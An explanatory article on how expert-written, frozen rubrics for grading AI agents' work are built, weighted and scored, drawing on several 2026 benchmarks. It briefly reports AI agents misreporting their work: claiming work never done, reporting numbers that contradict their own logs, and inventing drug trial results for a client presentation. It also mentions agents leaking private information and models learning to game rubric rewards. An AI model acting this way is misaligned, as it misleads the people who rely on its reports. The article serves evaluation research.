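# Expert-written, frozen rubrics for grading AI work products: how they are built, how far graders agree, and how they can reward the wrong things

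## What an expert-written rubric is and why AI work is graded with one

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight for each criterion to show how much it counts. Teachers have marked essays with rubrics for about half a century. Researchers and AI companies now use them to grade AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program. The agent hands over a finished work product, such as a memo, a financial model, a slide deck, a research paper or a code change. In an expert-written rubric, someone who practises the relevant profession writes or approves the criteria, such as a banker for a valuation or a physicist for a physics paper.

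Work of this kind rarely comes with an answer key. Suppose an investment firm is considering buying a mid-sized manufacturer and asks an agent for a memo that values the company and recommends whether to bid. The agent has the company's accounts, some market data and a short instruction. It must choose a valuation method, pick comparable companies, forecast cash flows and set a discount rate, the annual rate used to convert future money into today's value. Two competent analysts would make different choices and reach different figures, say $440 million and $465 million, and a sensible manager could accept either memo.

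*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) consists of 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do in their jobs. The prompts state objectives and constraints but deliberately leave the method, the comparable companies and the assumptions to the agent, because senior bankers assign work that way.

### Four ways to grade the memo

Exact match, in which a program compares the agent's answer with a stored one, takes the least effort. It suits questions with a single right answer and can also work for some documents. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, programs score document tasks by comparing paragraphs or fields with the expected text. Exact match doesn't work for the valuation memo. If the stored answer is $440 million, the good memo at $465 million fails, while a memo that reached $440 million through two errors that cancelled out passes. Accepting a range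 of values would pass the good memo, but it would still pass the one with the errors.

Automatic tests go further, because a program runs the work or recomputes its results. In *AGIBenchmark*, the code scorers run public and hidden tests, and the data scorers recalculate means and intervals from the raw rows, all without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. A similar test of the memo's spreadsheet could confirm that the forecast cash flows, discounted at the stated rate, add up to the stated value. It could not check whether 9% was a defensible rate for this manufacturer, or whether the memo explains the risks well enough for a manager to act on it. In *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call tasks like this "non-verifiable", meaning that a program's exact checks cannot fully determine success.

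In a blind comparison, an expert reads the agent's memo and a human professional's, both unlabeled, and picks the better one. The agent's score is the share of comparisons it wins. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this as its main measure across 44 occupations, and each comparison took more than an hour. The expert can respond to qualities that nobody thought to write down, including style and layout. The measure also has no ceiling, because a stronger memo can always replace the human one as the baseline. But the result is only relative, so a memo that beats a poor one may still be unfit to send. A loss also doesn't show what was wrong with the memo unless the expert writes out the reasons, and experts must repeat the comparisons for every new version of the agent.

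A rubric takes up most of the expert's time at the start, when they write down what an acceptable memo must contain and get right. A person or an AI model can then apply the list to any number of memos. The criteria can cover professional judgment, and grading produces an itemised list of failures. In one *BankerToolBench* task, an agent building a financial model of a merger added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from operating expenses. The banker's rubric had a criterion for this, so grading identified the specific error.

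The weakness is that graders assess only what the criteria cover. The memo would get no credit for a brilliant observation about the manufacturer's pension liabilities if no criterion covered it, and it would lose no points for a serious mistake not covered by any criterion.

Evaluators often combine these methods. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out physics research and write it up, an automatic verifier checks whether the results are correct. A separate reviewer agent uses a rubric to judge how well the research agent conducted and communicated its work. Some of the rubric's criteria concern invented results and the literature search. The reviewer has to check these in the research agent's code and logs, because problems would not be visible in the paper alone.

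A rubric may be close to the only practical way to grade work on open research questions. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. None of the 15 problems had a reference answer. Nine agents each wrote one paper per problem, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Of these papers, 114 failed on integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

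Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they ask whether a paper is honest, complete and up to the scientist's stated standard in place of the harder question of whether it is good science. This substitution is reasonable for a research problem with no known solution. But the scientists' conditions are necessary, not sufficient, for a good paper, since one that meets them all could still be dull or unimportant.

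### The parts of a rubric

The valuation memo will serve as the running example, with a rubric of five criteria. The dollar figures are illustrative.

| Criterion | Weight | A grader marks it as met when |
|---|---|---|
| Value within the supported range | 10 | the memo's estimate lies between $420 million and $480 million |
| Recommendation follows from the valuation | 5 | the advice on whether to bid, and at what price, fits the memo's own estimate |
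| Discount rate stated and sourced | 5 | the memo gives the rate and shows where it comes from |
| Sensitivity table included | 3 | a table shows how the value moves when the main assumptions change |
| House formatting followed | 1 | headings, fonts and number formats match the firm's template |

A criterion is one statement that a grader marks as met or not met, or scores on a short scale. It should be possible for a piece of work to fail one criterion and pass the others. For example, a memo that values the company at $450 million and then recommends paying $520 million without explanation meets the range criterion but fails the recommendation criterion. The weights follow the scale in *BankerToolBench*, which uses 10 for critical, 5 for major, 3 for minor and 1 for nice to have. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) formally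 defines a rubric as a set of M pairs (cᵢ, wᵢ), where cᵢ is a statement in ordinary language and wᵢ is a non-zero number expressing its importance. A negative weight penalises something the rubric's author does not want to see.

A rubric with five criteria is short by current standards, but some are shorter. The *BankerToolBench* rubrics average 150 criteria per task. According to Lau and colleagues, the investment-banking tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark that also covers consulting and law, are typically graded on fewer than three criteria.

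The grader is the person or AI system (a "model grader") that applies the rubric. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a model grader checks each criterion against the files the agent produced and any changes the agent made to the systems it worked in.

A reference deliverable is a work product that a human expert made for the same task, which the rubric's author uses to write or check the rubric. In *BankerToolBench*, a banker completes each task first, which takes five hours on average and up to 21. For the manufacturer, the reference deliverable would be a banker's own memo. The range of $420 million to $480 million would come from that memo and the banker's view of which other assumptions the evidence could support. A rubric can also be written without a reference deliverable, as the follow-up papers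 in *Into the Unknown* show.

In a frozen rubric, the evaluators fix the criteria, weights and grading instructions before the graded runs and do not change them in response to the results. Every agent is therefore graded against the same list. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising clinical evidence, describes a plan for freezing its rubrics. If several physicians review the drafts, each works independently, and they resolve in writing any criteria on which their decisions differ before the author freezes the rubrics as version 1.0. The rubrics were still drafts at publication.

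A frozen rubric can be either hidden from the agent or disclosed to it. Lau and colleagues intend agents to work without seeing the criteria, much as a junior banker works without seeing the manager's mental checklist. Lee and colleagues state every condition in the instructions, so that an agent cannot fail because it did not know what was required.

### Analytic and holistic rubrics

The memo's rubric is analytic, meaning that the grader decides each criterion separately and a formula combines the decisions. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one verdict on the whole piece. Both kinds arose because experienced readers in schools gave the same essay very different marks.

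In 1961 Paul Diederich and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the US asked 53 readers to grade 300 student essays without giving them any standards. The readers' grades agreed poorly. The researchers then analysed the readers' comments and found that they were responding to five things: ideas, form, flavor (style and sincerity), mechanics and wording. Only mechanics and wording correlated with scores on the writing tests of the day (recounted in Suskie, 2015, *An assessment beach read*), so those tests missed much of what readers cared about.

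Diederich later turned the factors into an early analytic rubric, a rating slip with eight criteria, each scored on a five-point scale, with double weight for ideas and organization. In *Review Essay*, a reassessment of Diederich's career, Haswell (2014) argues that Diederich meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers sort out their disagreements, and that using it to give papers a single score went against that intention. AI evaluators mostly want a single score from a rubric.

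The holistic approach took hold at ETS at about the same time. In a 1966 study led by Fred Godshalk, readers read each essay quickly and gave it a 3, a 2 or a 1 for its total effect. They had discussed sample essays beforehand to set a shared standard. Richard Lloyd-Jones was one of the first to call a scoring guide a "rubric" in print, using the word for a five-point holistic guide in 1977.

Some education researchers now reserve the word "rubric" for a tool that describes several levels of quality under each criterion, and would call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. By that standard, the *BankerToolBench* rubrics are long checklists. ETS's *constructed response guidelines* define a rubric more broadly, as any framework of criteria or scales for evaluating responses. AI researchers generally use the broader definition.

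Rao and Callison-Burch make analytic scoring the default for model graders, with the model judging each criterion in a separate call. Judging all the criteria at once risks a halo effect, in which an attractive layout raises the score for reasoning. Separate verdicts also help evaluators see which criteria graders disagree about, and help developers see what to fix.

The opposing case comes from schools. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* argues that an open-ended task lets the writer decide what to attempt, so the marker needs similar freedom to judge the result. The company, which sells essay assessment, reports that human judges are accurate and consistent when asked only which of two responses is better. It concedes that AI judges need somewhat more guidance.

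### A consistent measure can still be wrong

Evaluators need a rubric to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeated or independent grading gives the same result, and valid if the score measures the quality people take it to measure. Aich and colleagues, borrowing from educational measurement, treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

In an experiment by No More Marking, school essays with more false statements had, on average, received higher marks from teachers and AI judges. The company took a sample from about 4,000 essays on the Battle of Hastings and had an AI model pick out every factual claim in the sampled essays and judge whether it was true. Staff reviewed the results and found them broadly correct. They had expected accurate essays to have earned somewhat better marks.

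Pupils who write more and attempt more have more chances to make mistakes. One of the best essays dated the battle to February 1066 instead of October, while one of the worst, which broke off mid-sentence, contained no errors.

Counting false statements is fairly repeatable. Two careful checkers with a good encyclopedia would get nearly the same number for most essays, but that number would be a bad guide to which essay was better. The same count would work well as the score for a short quiz on dates and names, where every pupil faces the same questions, so validity depends on what the count is meant to measure. The memo raises the same problem, because a rubric that took off a point for each debatable figure would favour an agent that included very few figures.

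### What the scores are for

Most published rubric scores are used to compare models. For that purpose, only the models' order and the gaps between their scores matter, so a criterion that is too strict for every model does little harm. Lau and colleagues recommend their score for such comparisons and caution that a weighted percentage of criteria is hard to interpret by itself.

Deciding what to delegate is more demanding than ranking models, because a firm needs to know whether a memo can go to the client, and a memo that is better than another model's may still be unusable. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 was the best of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested, and it met a little over half of the rubric criteria. Bankers who rated the models' work separately, without the rubrics, judged none of it ready to send without changes. Newer models have since replaced all nine, but buyers of AI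 services still find it difficult to decide from a percentage score whether they can use the work.

Developers also use rubric verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in *RAR^2* (2026). This training adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. A mistake in the rubric then affects the model's behaviour as well as its ranking, because the model learns to produce whatever earns points.

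## How experts turn professional judgment into criteria

Professionals often apply standards they have never written down. A senior banker may see at once that a valuation memo isn't ready for a client, yet struggle to list everything a good memo needs. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to recover such standards from reviewers' comments on drafts. An AI model proposes criteria that would explain the comments, uses them to predict comments on other passages, and revises them where the predictions miss. Across nine sets of comments, the criteria raised the average match between predicted and target comments from 2.9 to 4.9 out of 10, but still missed much of what the comments contained.

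For *BankerToolBench*, a banker did each task, compared the result with an AI agent's attempt, and wrote down what separates acceptable work from unacceptable work.

### From a finished task to a draft rubric

The 172 bankers who built the tasks spent more than 5,700 hours on them. They had worked in investment banking for 3.4 years on average, and 85% were analysts or associates, the two most junior ranks. The rubrics therefore reflect the standards of people who prepare this kind of work more than those of the senior bankers who receive it. Every contributor passed a test of banking knowledge and accuracy, which included drafting criteria and finding faults in existing ones. They then spent a day learning to write rubrics.

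An expert writing a task starts from a job they once did at their own bank and writes a prompt close to the request their manager made. They then complete the task with the tools and data that the agents will have, adding files if something is missing. The result becomes the reference deliverable. The expert also records the steps they took, the judgment calls they made and the parts of the work that matter most.

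When rubric authors do the task first, they confirm that it can be done with the data supplied and notice decisions they might otherwise overlook. For example, a banker writing a valuation memo on a manufacturer might find that the company's accounts support two debt figures, one with leases and one without, and that the choice changes the price a buyer should pay. A criterion can then require the memo to say which figure it uses.

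Next, the project team runs an AI agent on the same prompt, and the author compares the two results. Agents make mistakes that a banker might not think to rule out. For example, one agent was asked for a spreadsheet showing how a merger would affect the buyer's earnings per share. It did the calculations in a separate program and pasted in the results, so changing the purchase price changed nothing else. Bankers consider such a model unusable. The rubrics for two of the published example tasks, a merger model and a valuation of Uber, both include a criterion that calculated values must be live formulas.

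An author who makes this comparison may write criteria that fit one agent's mistakes too closely. Lau and colleagues had reviewers look for criteria that were nitpicking or too specific to a single AI output. Other benchmark builders have gone further and used AI attempts to change the tasks themselves. For *APEX-Agents*, experts collected answers from leading agents as they wrote their tasks, and used them to make the tasks harder. For *FrontierScience*, a set of science problems from OpenAI, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) threw out or heavily changed research problems if the company's internal models scored highly on their rubrics, so they expect the benchmark to be biased against those models.

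In *BankerToolBench*, a second experienced banker reviews each draft task's prompt, reference deliverable and rubric. The task's author revises the draft, and the two repeat this process until both are satisfied. Two final reviewers then accept or reject the task, and a rejection from either sends it back to the second banker. Before each human review, an AI model flags problems such as duplicate criteria. When the human reviewers find a fault in the reference deliverable, it often leads them to one in the rubric or the prompt. Many draft tasks did not reach the final set.

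Each rubric therefore has the agreement of at least four bankers. They all accepted an existing list, which is easier than each writing the same list independently.

### Why the committees' rubrics varied

Before the team settled on a format, committees of bankers graded one another's work and AI-generated work without set criteria. The same kinds of complaint kept coming up, and experienced bankers sorted them into six categories. The table applies these categories to the manufacturer memo.

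| Category | What it covers | Example for the valuation memo |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Correctness | method, formulas and key figures | the estimate lies between $420 million and $480 million |
| Client Readiness & Presentation | layout, labels and polish | headings and number formats match the firm's template |
| Instruction Following | what the request asked for | the memo includes the sensitivity table that the manager requested |
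| Transparency & Auditability | sources, assumptions and judgment calls | the memo shows where the discount rate comes from |
| Internal Consistency | agreement between figures in different places | the advice on price fits the memo's own estimate |
| Risk & Compliance | risks, caveats and legal disclaimers | the memo explains how the pension liabilities could affect the price |

The last example is new because none of the five criteria in the memo's rubric falls under Risk & Compliance. Going through a fixed set of categories is an easy way to find such gaps.

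The categories did not settle what belonged in each rubric. Different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same files, much as Diederich's readers had responded to different qualities in the same student essays. Each task also needed many criteria of its own. The committees struggled to agree quickly, and Lau and colleagues write that the rubrics "varied haphazardly between similar tasks". An agent's scores on two similar valuations could therefore differ mainly because different people had written the criteria.

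The team then gave the bankers three aids. An AI model drafted criteria that they could adapt to the task. Senior bankers suggested targets for the number and weight of criteria in each category, with the most weight on Technical Correctness. Templates supplied ready-made criteria for each type of task, and the banker only had to fill in a key value. A template for company valuations might read "The estimate lies between $__ million and $__ million", and the banker writing the manufacturer task would enter 420 and 480.

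Templates make rubrics more alike, but they also copy their omissions into each rubric. If the valuation template has no line for pension liabilities, every valuation rubric based on it will lack one unless its author notices. Templates also can't supply the values that a rubric checks for, so someone still has to do the task properly to find them.

The rubrics reached an average of 150 criteria because the bankers kept finding important details and flaws that shorter lists had missed. In a sample of 13 tasks with 1,356 criteria, 34% of the criteria concerned presentation, 26% technical correctness, and less than 1% (11 criteria) risk and compliance. The weights change how much each category counts, but an agent can still earn credit for presentation on many criteria.

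### Short rubrics and long ones

The *APEX-Agents* rubrics contain between 1 and 10 criteria, averaging 4.06. They include only what a response must have for the task to count as complete, and an agent passes only if it meets every criterion. The lists are short partly because 422 of the 480 tasks require a message rather than a file. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price from one file and earnings from another.

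A criterion that checks a single number can test several steps of the work, because an agent that picks the wrong share price or the wrong year's earnings will almost certainly get the ratio wrong. This works only when the request specifies the inputs and the method, which the request for the manufacturer memo does not do.

For each *APEX-Agents* task, an expert also wrote a "gold output", a reference deliverable with exactly the information requested, and graded it against the rubric. This check catches criteria that the expert's own answer fails, but it can't reveal criteria that wrongly fail a different good answer, because the answer and the rubric both reflect the same expert's view of the task.

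A second check partly filled this gap. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. The team found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or data labels in 10% of these tasks, then applied the fixes across the whole set. This rate is fairly low, but the rubrics had about four criteria each, and a rubric with 150 has many more places for a mistake.

*FrontierScience* falls between the two. Its research track consists of problems that a scientist with a PhD might meet within a larger project, each meant to take at least three to five hours. Each rubric awards up to 10 points for intermediate reasoning and the final answer, and Wang and colleagues count 7 points as a success. In a sample problem about synthesising a family of dye-like molecules, a response earns a full point for explaining why the traditional method gives chemists little control over certain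 positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without addressing those positions.

Giving credit for steps suits scientific reasoning because a sound argument may end in a slip and a poor one may reach the right answer by luck. It is also harder for the rubric's author, who has to decide which steps any good solution would need. At least two other experts reviewed each research problem, and the whole set then went through a final review. Olympiad problems in the same benchmark needed only one independent review because they have short, fixed answers. Wang and colleagues required more reviews for the research problems partly because they consider rubrics a newer and less precise way to grade.

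The main advantage of a long rubric is detail. It can show that a memo uses sensible comparable companies but fails to subtract the manufacturer's debt, and it can distinguish between two memos that would both fail a short rubric. It can also include criteria for flaws that only some experts would notice. But the routine criteria can outweigh the important ones, so a memo with a badly wrong valuation may still earn points for its headings, source notes and number formats.

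Results from a short rubric are easier to interpret, because a memo that meets every criterion has everything the rubric's author considered essential. But a memo with one small failure gets the same result as a blank page.

A rubric's length also changes the effect of grading mistakes. Suppose a grader gets each criterion wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. On a four-criterion rubric, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and one wrong verdict can turn a pass into a fail. On a 150-criterion rubric, the grader will make seven or eight mistakes on average, but these change a percentage score by about five points at most if the criteria have equal weight. In practice, mistakes often cluster, since a grader who misreads one table may get every criterion about it wrong.

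*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the *BankerToolBench* team, presents a method for generating rubrics with AI models. It argues that a rubric should have the fewest criteria that still separate good work from bad, cover the failures that occur and leave room for better models. Extra criteria add grading noise, raise computing costs and give experts more to review.

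Their results give this some support. They measured how closely each generated rubric's ranking of a set of AI responses matched the ranking from an expert's rubric, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The initial rubrics averaged about 21 criteria and scored 0.364. Adding criteria for gaps and overlooked flaws raised the average to 31 criteria and the score to 0.395. Removing misleading and shallow criteria then cut the average to about 27 and raised the score to 0.408. Both adding and removing criteria helped, so the content of the criteria seems to matter more than the number. However, each task called for a single written response, and a package of spreadsheets and slides may well need more criteria.

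### Rules for drafting a criterion

Tkachenko and colleagues wrote a style guide for the AI models that draft their criteria. They assumed that a grader would see one response and one criterion at a time, without the rest of the rubric. Each criterion must therefore make sense by itself, test one requirement and have a clear condition for passing. *BankerToolBench* reviewers apply most of the same rules to criteria drafted by bankers.

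For example, the guide rejects a criterion that gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 22.2 without naming the company or year. The corrected version names T-Mobile and the year ending December 31, 2024. The guide also splits a criterion that gives ratios for both T-Mobile and AT&T, so that a response with one correct ratio earns half the credit.

A poor criterion for the manufacturer memo might read: "The discount rate is appropriate and well supported, in line with the valuation above." Two graders could reasonably disagree about "appropriate" and "well supported". The criterion contains several requirements, and a grader who sees it alone won't know what "above" refers to. An author could replace it with three criteria:

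- The memo states the annual discount rate that it uses to value the manufacturer.
- The valuation of the manufacturer uses an annual discount rate between 8% and 10%.
- The memo shows the calculation, or names the source, behind its discount rate for the manufacturer.

A grader can check each of these criteria from the memo and its spreadsheet. The verdicts can also usefully differ, since a memo that uses 9% in the spreadsheet but never mentions the rate in the text meets the second criterion and fails the first.

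The memo's original rubric also falls short of this standard. "Discount rate stated and sourced" combines two requirements, so a memo that gives a rate without a source scores no better than one that gives no rate. A grader can't apply "House formatting followed" without the firm's template. The author could attach the template or spell out the rules, such as showing every dollar amount in millions with one decimal place.

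Splitting criteria can go too far. Tkachenko and colleagues allow one criterion to cover two facts if neither is worth much alone, such as a building's latitude and longitude. For the memo, an author might decide that a discount rate without a source is worthless to a manager and put both in one criterion.

A criterion can be perfectly clear and still test the wrong thing. The instructions for *Rubricon* include two questions to ask about each new criterion:

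- Could a response meet the criterion and still be wrong about the central question? If so, the author should drop the criterion or give it a low weight. A memo can include a neat sensitivity table and still have the wrong value, so the table deserves its small weight.
- Could a response answer the central question correctly by another valid route and fail the criterion? "Values the manufacturer by discounting its cash flows" has this problem, because an analyst could reach a sound value from the prices that buyers paid for similar companies. The author should drop the criterion or reword it to credit any valid method.

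These questions are harder to apply to professional work than to a problem with one answer. A manager may want the sensitivity table because the central estimate could be wrong. The rubric author has to decide whether a step is useful to the reader or is just how the author did the task.

The instructions also rule out criteria that require facts a response has no honest way to find. Suppose a criterion requires the memo to give the manufacturer's order backlog, but neither the prompt nor the files contain it. A grader who checks only for a figure will reward an agent that invents one and penalise an agent that points out the gap.

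Numerical criteria also need a tolerance, and its width should depend on how much the prompt leaves open. The prompt for the *BankerToolBench* merger task sets the price premium, the mix of cash and shares, and the fees, so the total funding for the deal should come out at about $122.6 billion. The criterion allows 5% either way to cover small differences in data, so an agent that reached $119.3 billion passed.

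The Uber valuation has a criterion with the same 5% tolerance around $84.5 billion. Its prompt sets the discount rate and the multiple of earnings used for the company's value at the end of the forecast, but leaves growth in revenue and costs to the agent. The banker's model has revenue growing 7% a year, after growth of 18% in 2024. If revenue in that model grew 8% a year and costs stayed the same, the value would rise by roughly half. The criterion would therefore fail a careful analyst whose forecast was only slightly more optimistic than the banker's. The agent in the published example reached $174.7 billion with much higher profit margins, but its work had serious faults whatever the right valuation was, because it used no formulas.

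The range for the manufacturer memo avoids this problem if its author has worked out which other assumptions the evidence supports. Working that out takes longer than adding 5% to each side of the author's own answer.

### Letting AI models draft the criteria

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from the financial AI company LinqAlpha, uses models for most of the work of writing rubrics. Experts write general guidance once, covering matters such as what evidence is acceptable and how to allocate points. Models turn this guidance into reusable criteria for 200 kinds of financial task, and the experts then mainly screen the criteria for problems and duplicates.

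For each new question, a writer model searches for sources, runs calculations and drafts criteria with the expected values, using only information available by a set date. A reviewer model from a different developer reopens the sources and recalculates the values, and a program checks the format and the points. A person steps in if the process fails.

Lee, Yun and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with expert rubrics from three public finance benchmarks. For each expert criterion, three AI judges voted on whether the generated rubric contained a criterion with the same requirement and expected value. The researchers also ran a looser comparison that ignored the expected value. The simplest alternative was to ask the writer model for a complete rubric in one call.

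| Expert rubrics from | *FinAutoRubric*, same demand and value | *FinAutoRubric*, same demand only | One call, same demand and value | One call, same demand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 60.8% | 77.7% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| FrontierFinance | 40.7% | 44.6% | 32.9% | 46.7% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 80.8% | 93.5% | 46.4% | 87.8% |

On two of the benchmarks, the model in a single call usually identified what the criteria should cover but often failed to give the expert's answer. A criterion without that answer, such as "States the company's value", would pass almost any memo, while "States a value between $420 million and $480 million" would fail a memo with the wrong value. Research and checking closed much of the gap on both benchmarks.

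The results for FrontierFinance were much lower, partly because of the expert rubrics. One question asked for Tesla's revenue breakdown in the most recent quarter, but seven of the expert's 16 criteria were about the full year, so a generated rubric that kept to the question couldn't match those seven.

Lee, Yun and colleagues therefore also ran a blind test that did not treat the expert rubrics as correct. For each of 45 questions, three analysts saw two unlabeled rubrics, one expert-written and one generated, and chose the one they would rather grade with. Of the 135 choices, 107 went to the generated rubric and 21 to the expert one, with 7 ties. All three analysts preferred the generated rubrics overall.

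This is a strong result, but the analysts worked for the company that built the system. The generated rubrics also divided 100 points into tenths, unlike the expert ones, so someone familiar with the company's format might have recognised them. Preferred rubrics were not always ready to use. On a scale where 5 meant that the analyst would use the rubric unchanged, the three analysts' average ratings were 4.7, 3.8 and 3.3 for the generated rubrics and between 2.6 and 3.0 for the expert rubrics.

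The analysts wanted different things from a rubric, so no single format will please every expert. One most often favoured rubrics that put more weight on the important results, and objected when an answer that stopped halfway still earned half the points. Another wanted credit for each step of a calculation, so that a grader could see where an error began. For this reason, that analyst preferred the expert's longer rubric on six questions. The analysts also found plainly poor choices in the generated rubrics. One gave half its points to the name and start date of a new chief executive, although most of the question was about the share price.

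Experts also made factual mistakes. Lee, Yun and colleagues report errors in three of the 45 expert rubrics. One listed two Intel divisions as having lost revenue in 2024, when revenue at both had grown. Another rubric in the set had inconsistent criteria. It covered the ratio of debt to earnings at the shopping company QVC and correctly gave earnings as $888 million. A later criterion required the answer to divide by $880 million, which gives 7.52, but the next required a final ratio of 7.45, so no response could meet both.

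An AI reviewer that recalculates every figure is well suited to catching mistakes like this, but it may be less good at noticing that a rubric answers the wrong question. In one case, a question about the restaurant chain Chipotle changed the number of new store openings, but the writer model applied the change to all the stores open at the end of the year. The system had recorded both readings, but the reviewer checked the rubric against the chosen one without questioning the choice, and passed it. The rubric then gave 55 points out of 100 to an answer with the same misreading and none to an answer based on new openings.

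Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve AI-generated rubrics, which they say still saves a lot of time compared with starting from nothing. But an expert who starts by reading 30 plausible criteria may correct them carefully and never think of the one that is missing. The rubric writers for *BankerToolBench* had already done the task themselves, so they were better placed to notice gaps.

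## How weights and pass marks turn criteria into a score

The usual formula for combining a grader's verdicts is a weighted percentage:

Score = 100 × Σ(w·p) / Σw

Here w is a criterion's weight, p is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ means the sum over the whole rubric. Lau and colleagues score each *BankerToolBench* task this way and average over the 100 tasks. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with weights from 1 to 5, for 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts and scans. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.3%.

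The weights in the valuation memo's rubric add up to 24. If a memo values the manufacturer at $610 million, above the rubric's upper limit of $480 million, but meets the other four criteria, it earns 14 points, or about 58%. A score that low would at least make a manager suspicious.

Now suppose the author expands the rubric to 150 criteria with an average weight of 4, for a total of 600 points. The range criterion keeps its weight of 10, and the memo still fails only that criterion. The memo now earns 590 of 600 points, or about 98%, but a client who relied on it could still overpay by more than $100 million.

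### Subtracting points for faults

Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. Suppose the author of the memo's rubric adds the criterion "The memo gives a figure that the company's accounts contradict", with a weight of −10. Evaluators score such a criterion in one of two ways.

Two papers differ in how they score criteria with negative weights, which describe faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that awards the points to work that avoids the fault, then divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses a formula that deducts the points from work that has the fault, then divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. In that paper, 415 of the 3,934 criteria have negative weights.

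| Memo | Credit for avoiding the fault | Deduction for having it |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all five criteria, no fault | 34/34 = 100% | 24/24 = 100% |
| Meets all five criteria, has the fault | 24/34 = 71% | 14/24 = 58% |
| Blank page | 10/34 = 29% | 0/24 = 0% |

For any one task, the two formulas rank memos in the same order, because each score is a rescaled version of the other. The difference matters when someone reads a score by itself, since the first formula gives a blank page 29% for containing no false figures. The formulas can also rank models differently when scores are averaged over many tasks, because the rescaling depends on how many fault points each rubric has.

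### How small credits hide a fatal error

All these formulas are compensatory, meaning points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. This is often fair, since a memo with thin sourcing and an excellent sensitivity table may be as useful as one with the opposite strengths. But a manager can't use a memo with the wrong value, however good the rest is. Yet in the long rubric, ten correct formatting details at weight 1 count for as much as the right value.

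Weight tiers are the mildest remedy. The *BankerToolBench* tiers of 1, 3, 5 and 10 make a critical criterion count ten times as much as a nice-to-have. But a criterion's share of the score also depends on how many other criteria there are. The range criterion would need a weight of about 420 in the long rubric for the wrong value to lower the score by 42 points, as it does in the short one.

The rubrics in *MKA* have the same problem. They average 71 criteria with a mean weight of about 2.6, so work that fails one criterion of the highest weight loses less than 3 points. About 30% of the criteria are labeled with the other criteria they depend on, but these links don't affect the score, so a conclusion can earn full credit even if the calculation behind it fails.

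A fatal error often causes other failures that lower the score further. The merger model with pasted-in results, for example, scored only 22 out of 100. An isolated error is more likely to leave the score high. Another agent in *BankerToolBench* had to compare several drugs and cite its sources. It found no filings for one of them, so it made up trial results and put them in the presentation. A single invented figure can discredit a whole analysis with a client, yet it might lower the score by only a point or two in a rubric of 150 criteria. Lau and colleagues warn that even work scoring above 95 may be unfit to send.

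### Setting a pass mark

A threshold, such as 7 out of 10 points in *FrontierScience*, turns the score into a pass or fail. Wang and colleagues calibrated the research problems so that 7 or 8 points would mean a successful solution, and the best models they tested succeeded 25% of the time. They note that other evaluators could use a different threshold or report average points.

Under this rule, points earned on some items can still make up for points lost on others. In the problem about dye-like molecules, items such as the explanation of the molecules' reactivity carry one point each, so an answer could get three of them completely wrong and still pass. That is reasonable if no single wrong step ruins the answer.

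Lau and colleagues based their pass mark on bankers' opinions. In 172 ratings, 21 bankers judged work by two models without using the rubrics, on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is". The researchers counted a 4 (needs light edits) or a 5 as acceptable, looked for the score that best separated acceptable work from the rest, and settled on 80. Work above that mark was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work below it. One banker's verdict predicted another's only slightly better, with a ratio of 3.68.

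This ratio doesn't show how often work above the mark is acceptable. Rates of acceptable work of 67% above the mark and 20% below it would give 3.35, but so would 6.7% and 2%. The researchers also chose the mark using the same ratings they used to calculate the ratio, so the ratio is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new work.

### Requiring every criterion

The strictest rule is all-or-nothing grading. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 everyday tasks, 90 of which have rubrics. A typical rubric has seven or eight criteria. Some check that the work is correct, and others check that the agent did nothing harmful or prohibited, such as revealing private information in an email. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

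Under this rule, meeting other criteria can't make up for failing one, which is especially valuable for safety. Of the 40,871 runs that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11%) failed a safety criterion. With seven or eight equally weighted criteria, a run whose only failure was on a safety criterion would still have scored about 87%.

A pass mark can fail good work over a small omission. In one task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 846 runs, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required sources. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

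The criterion is legitimate because the request asked for the sources, and they would help the user check the choice. It is harder to justify treating a missing file name the same as recommending a restaurant that is closed that evening. This affects much of the benchmark, since 77 tasks have at least one criterion about naming sources.

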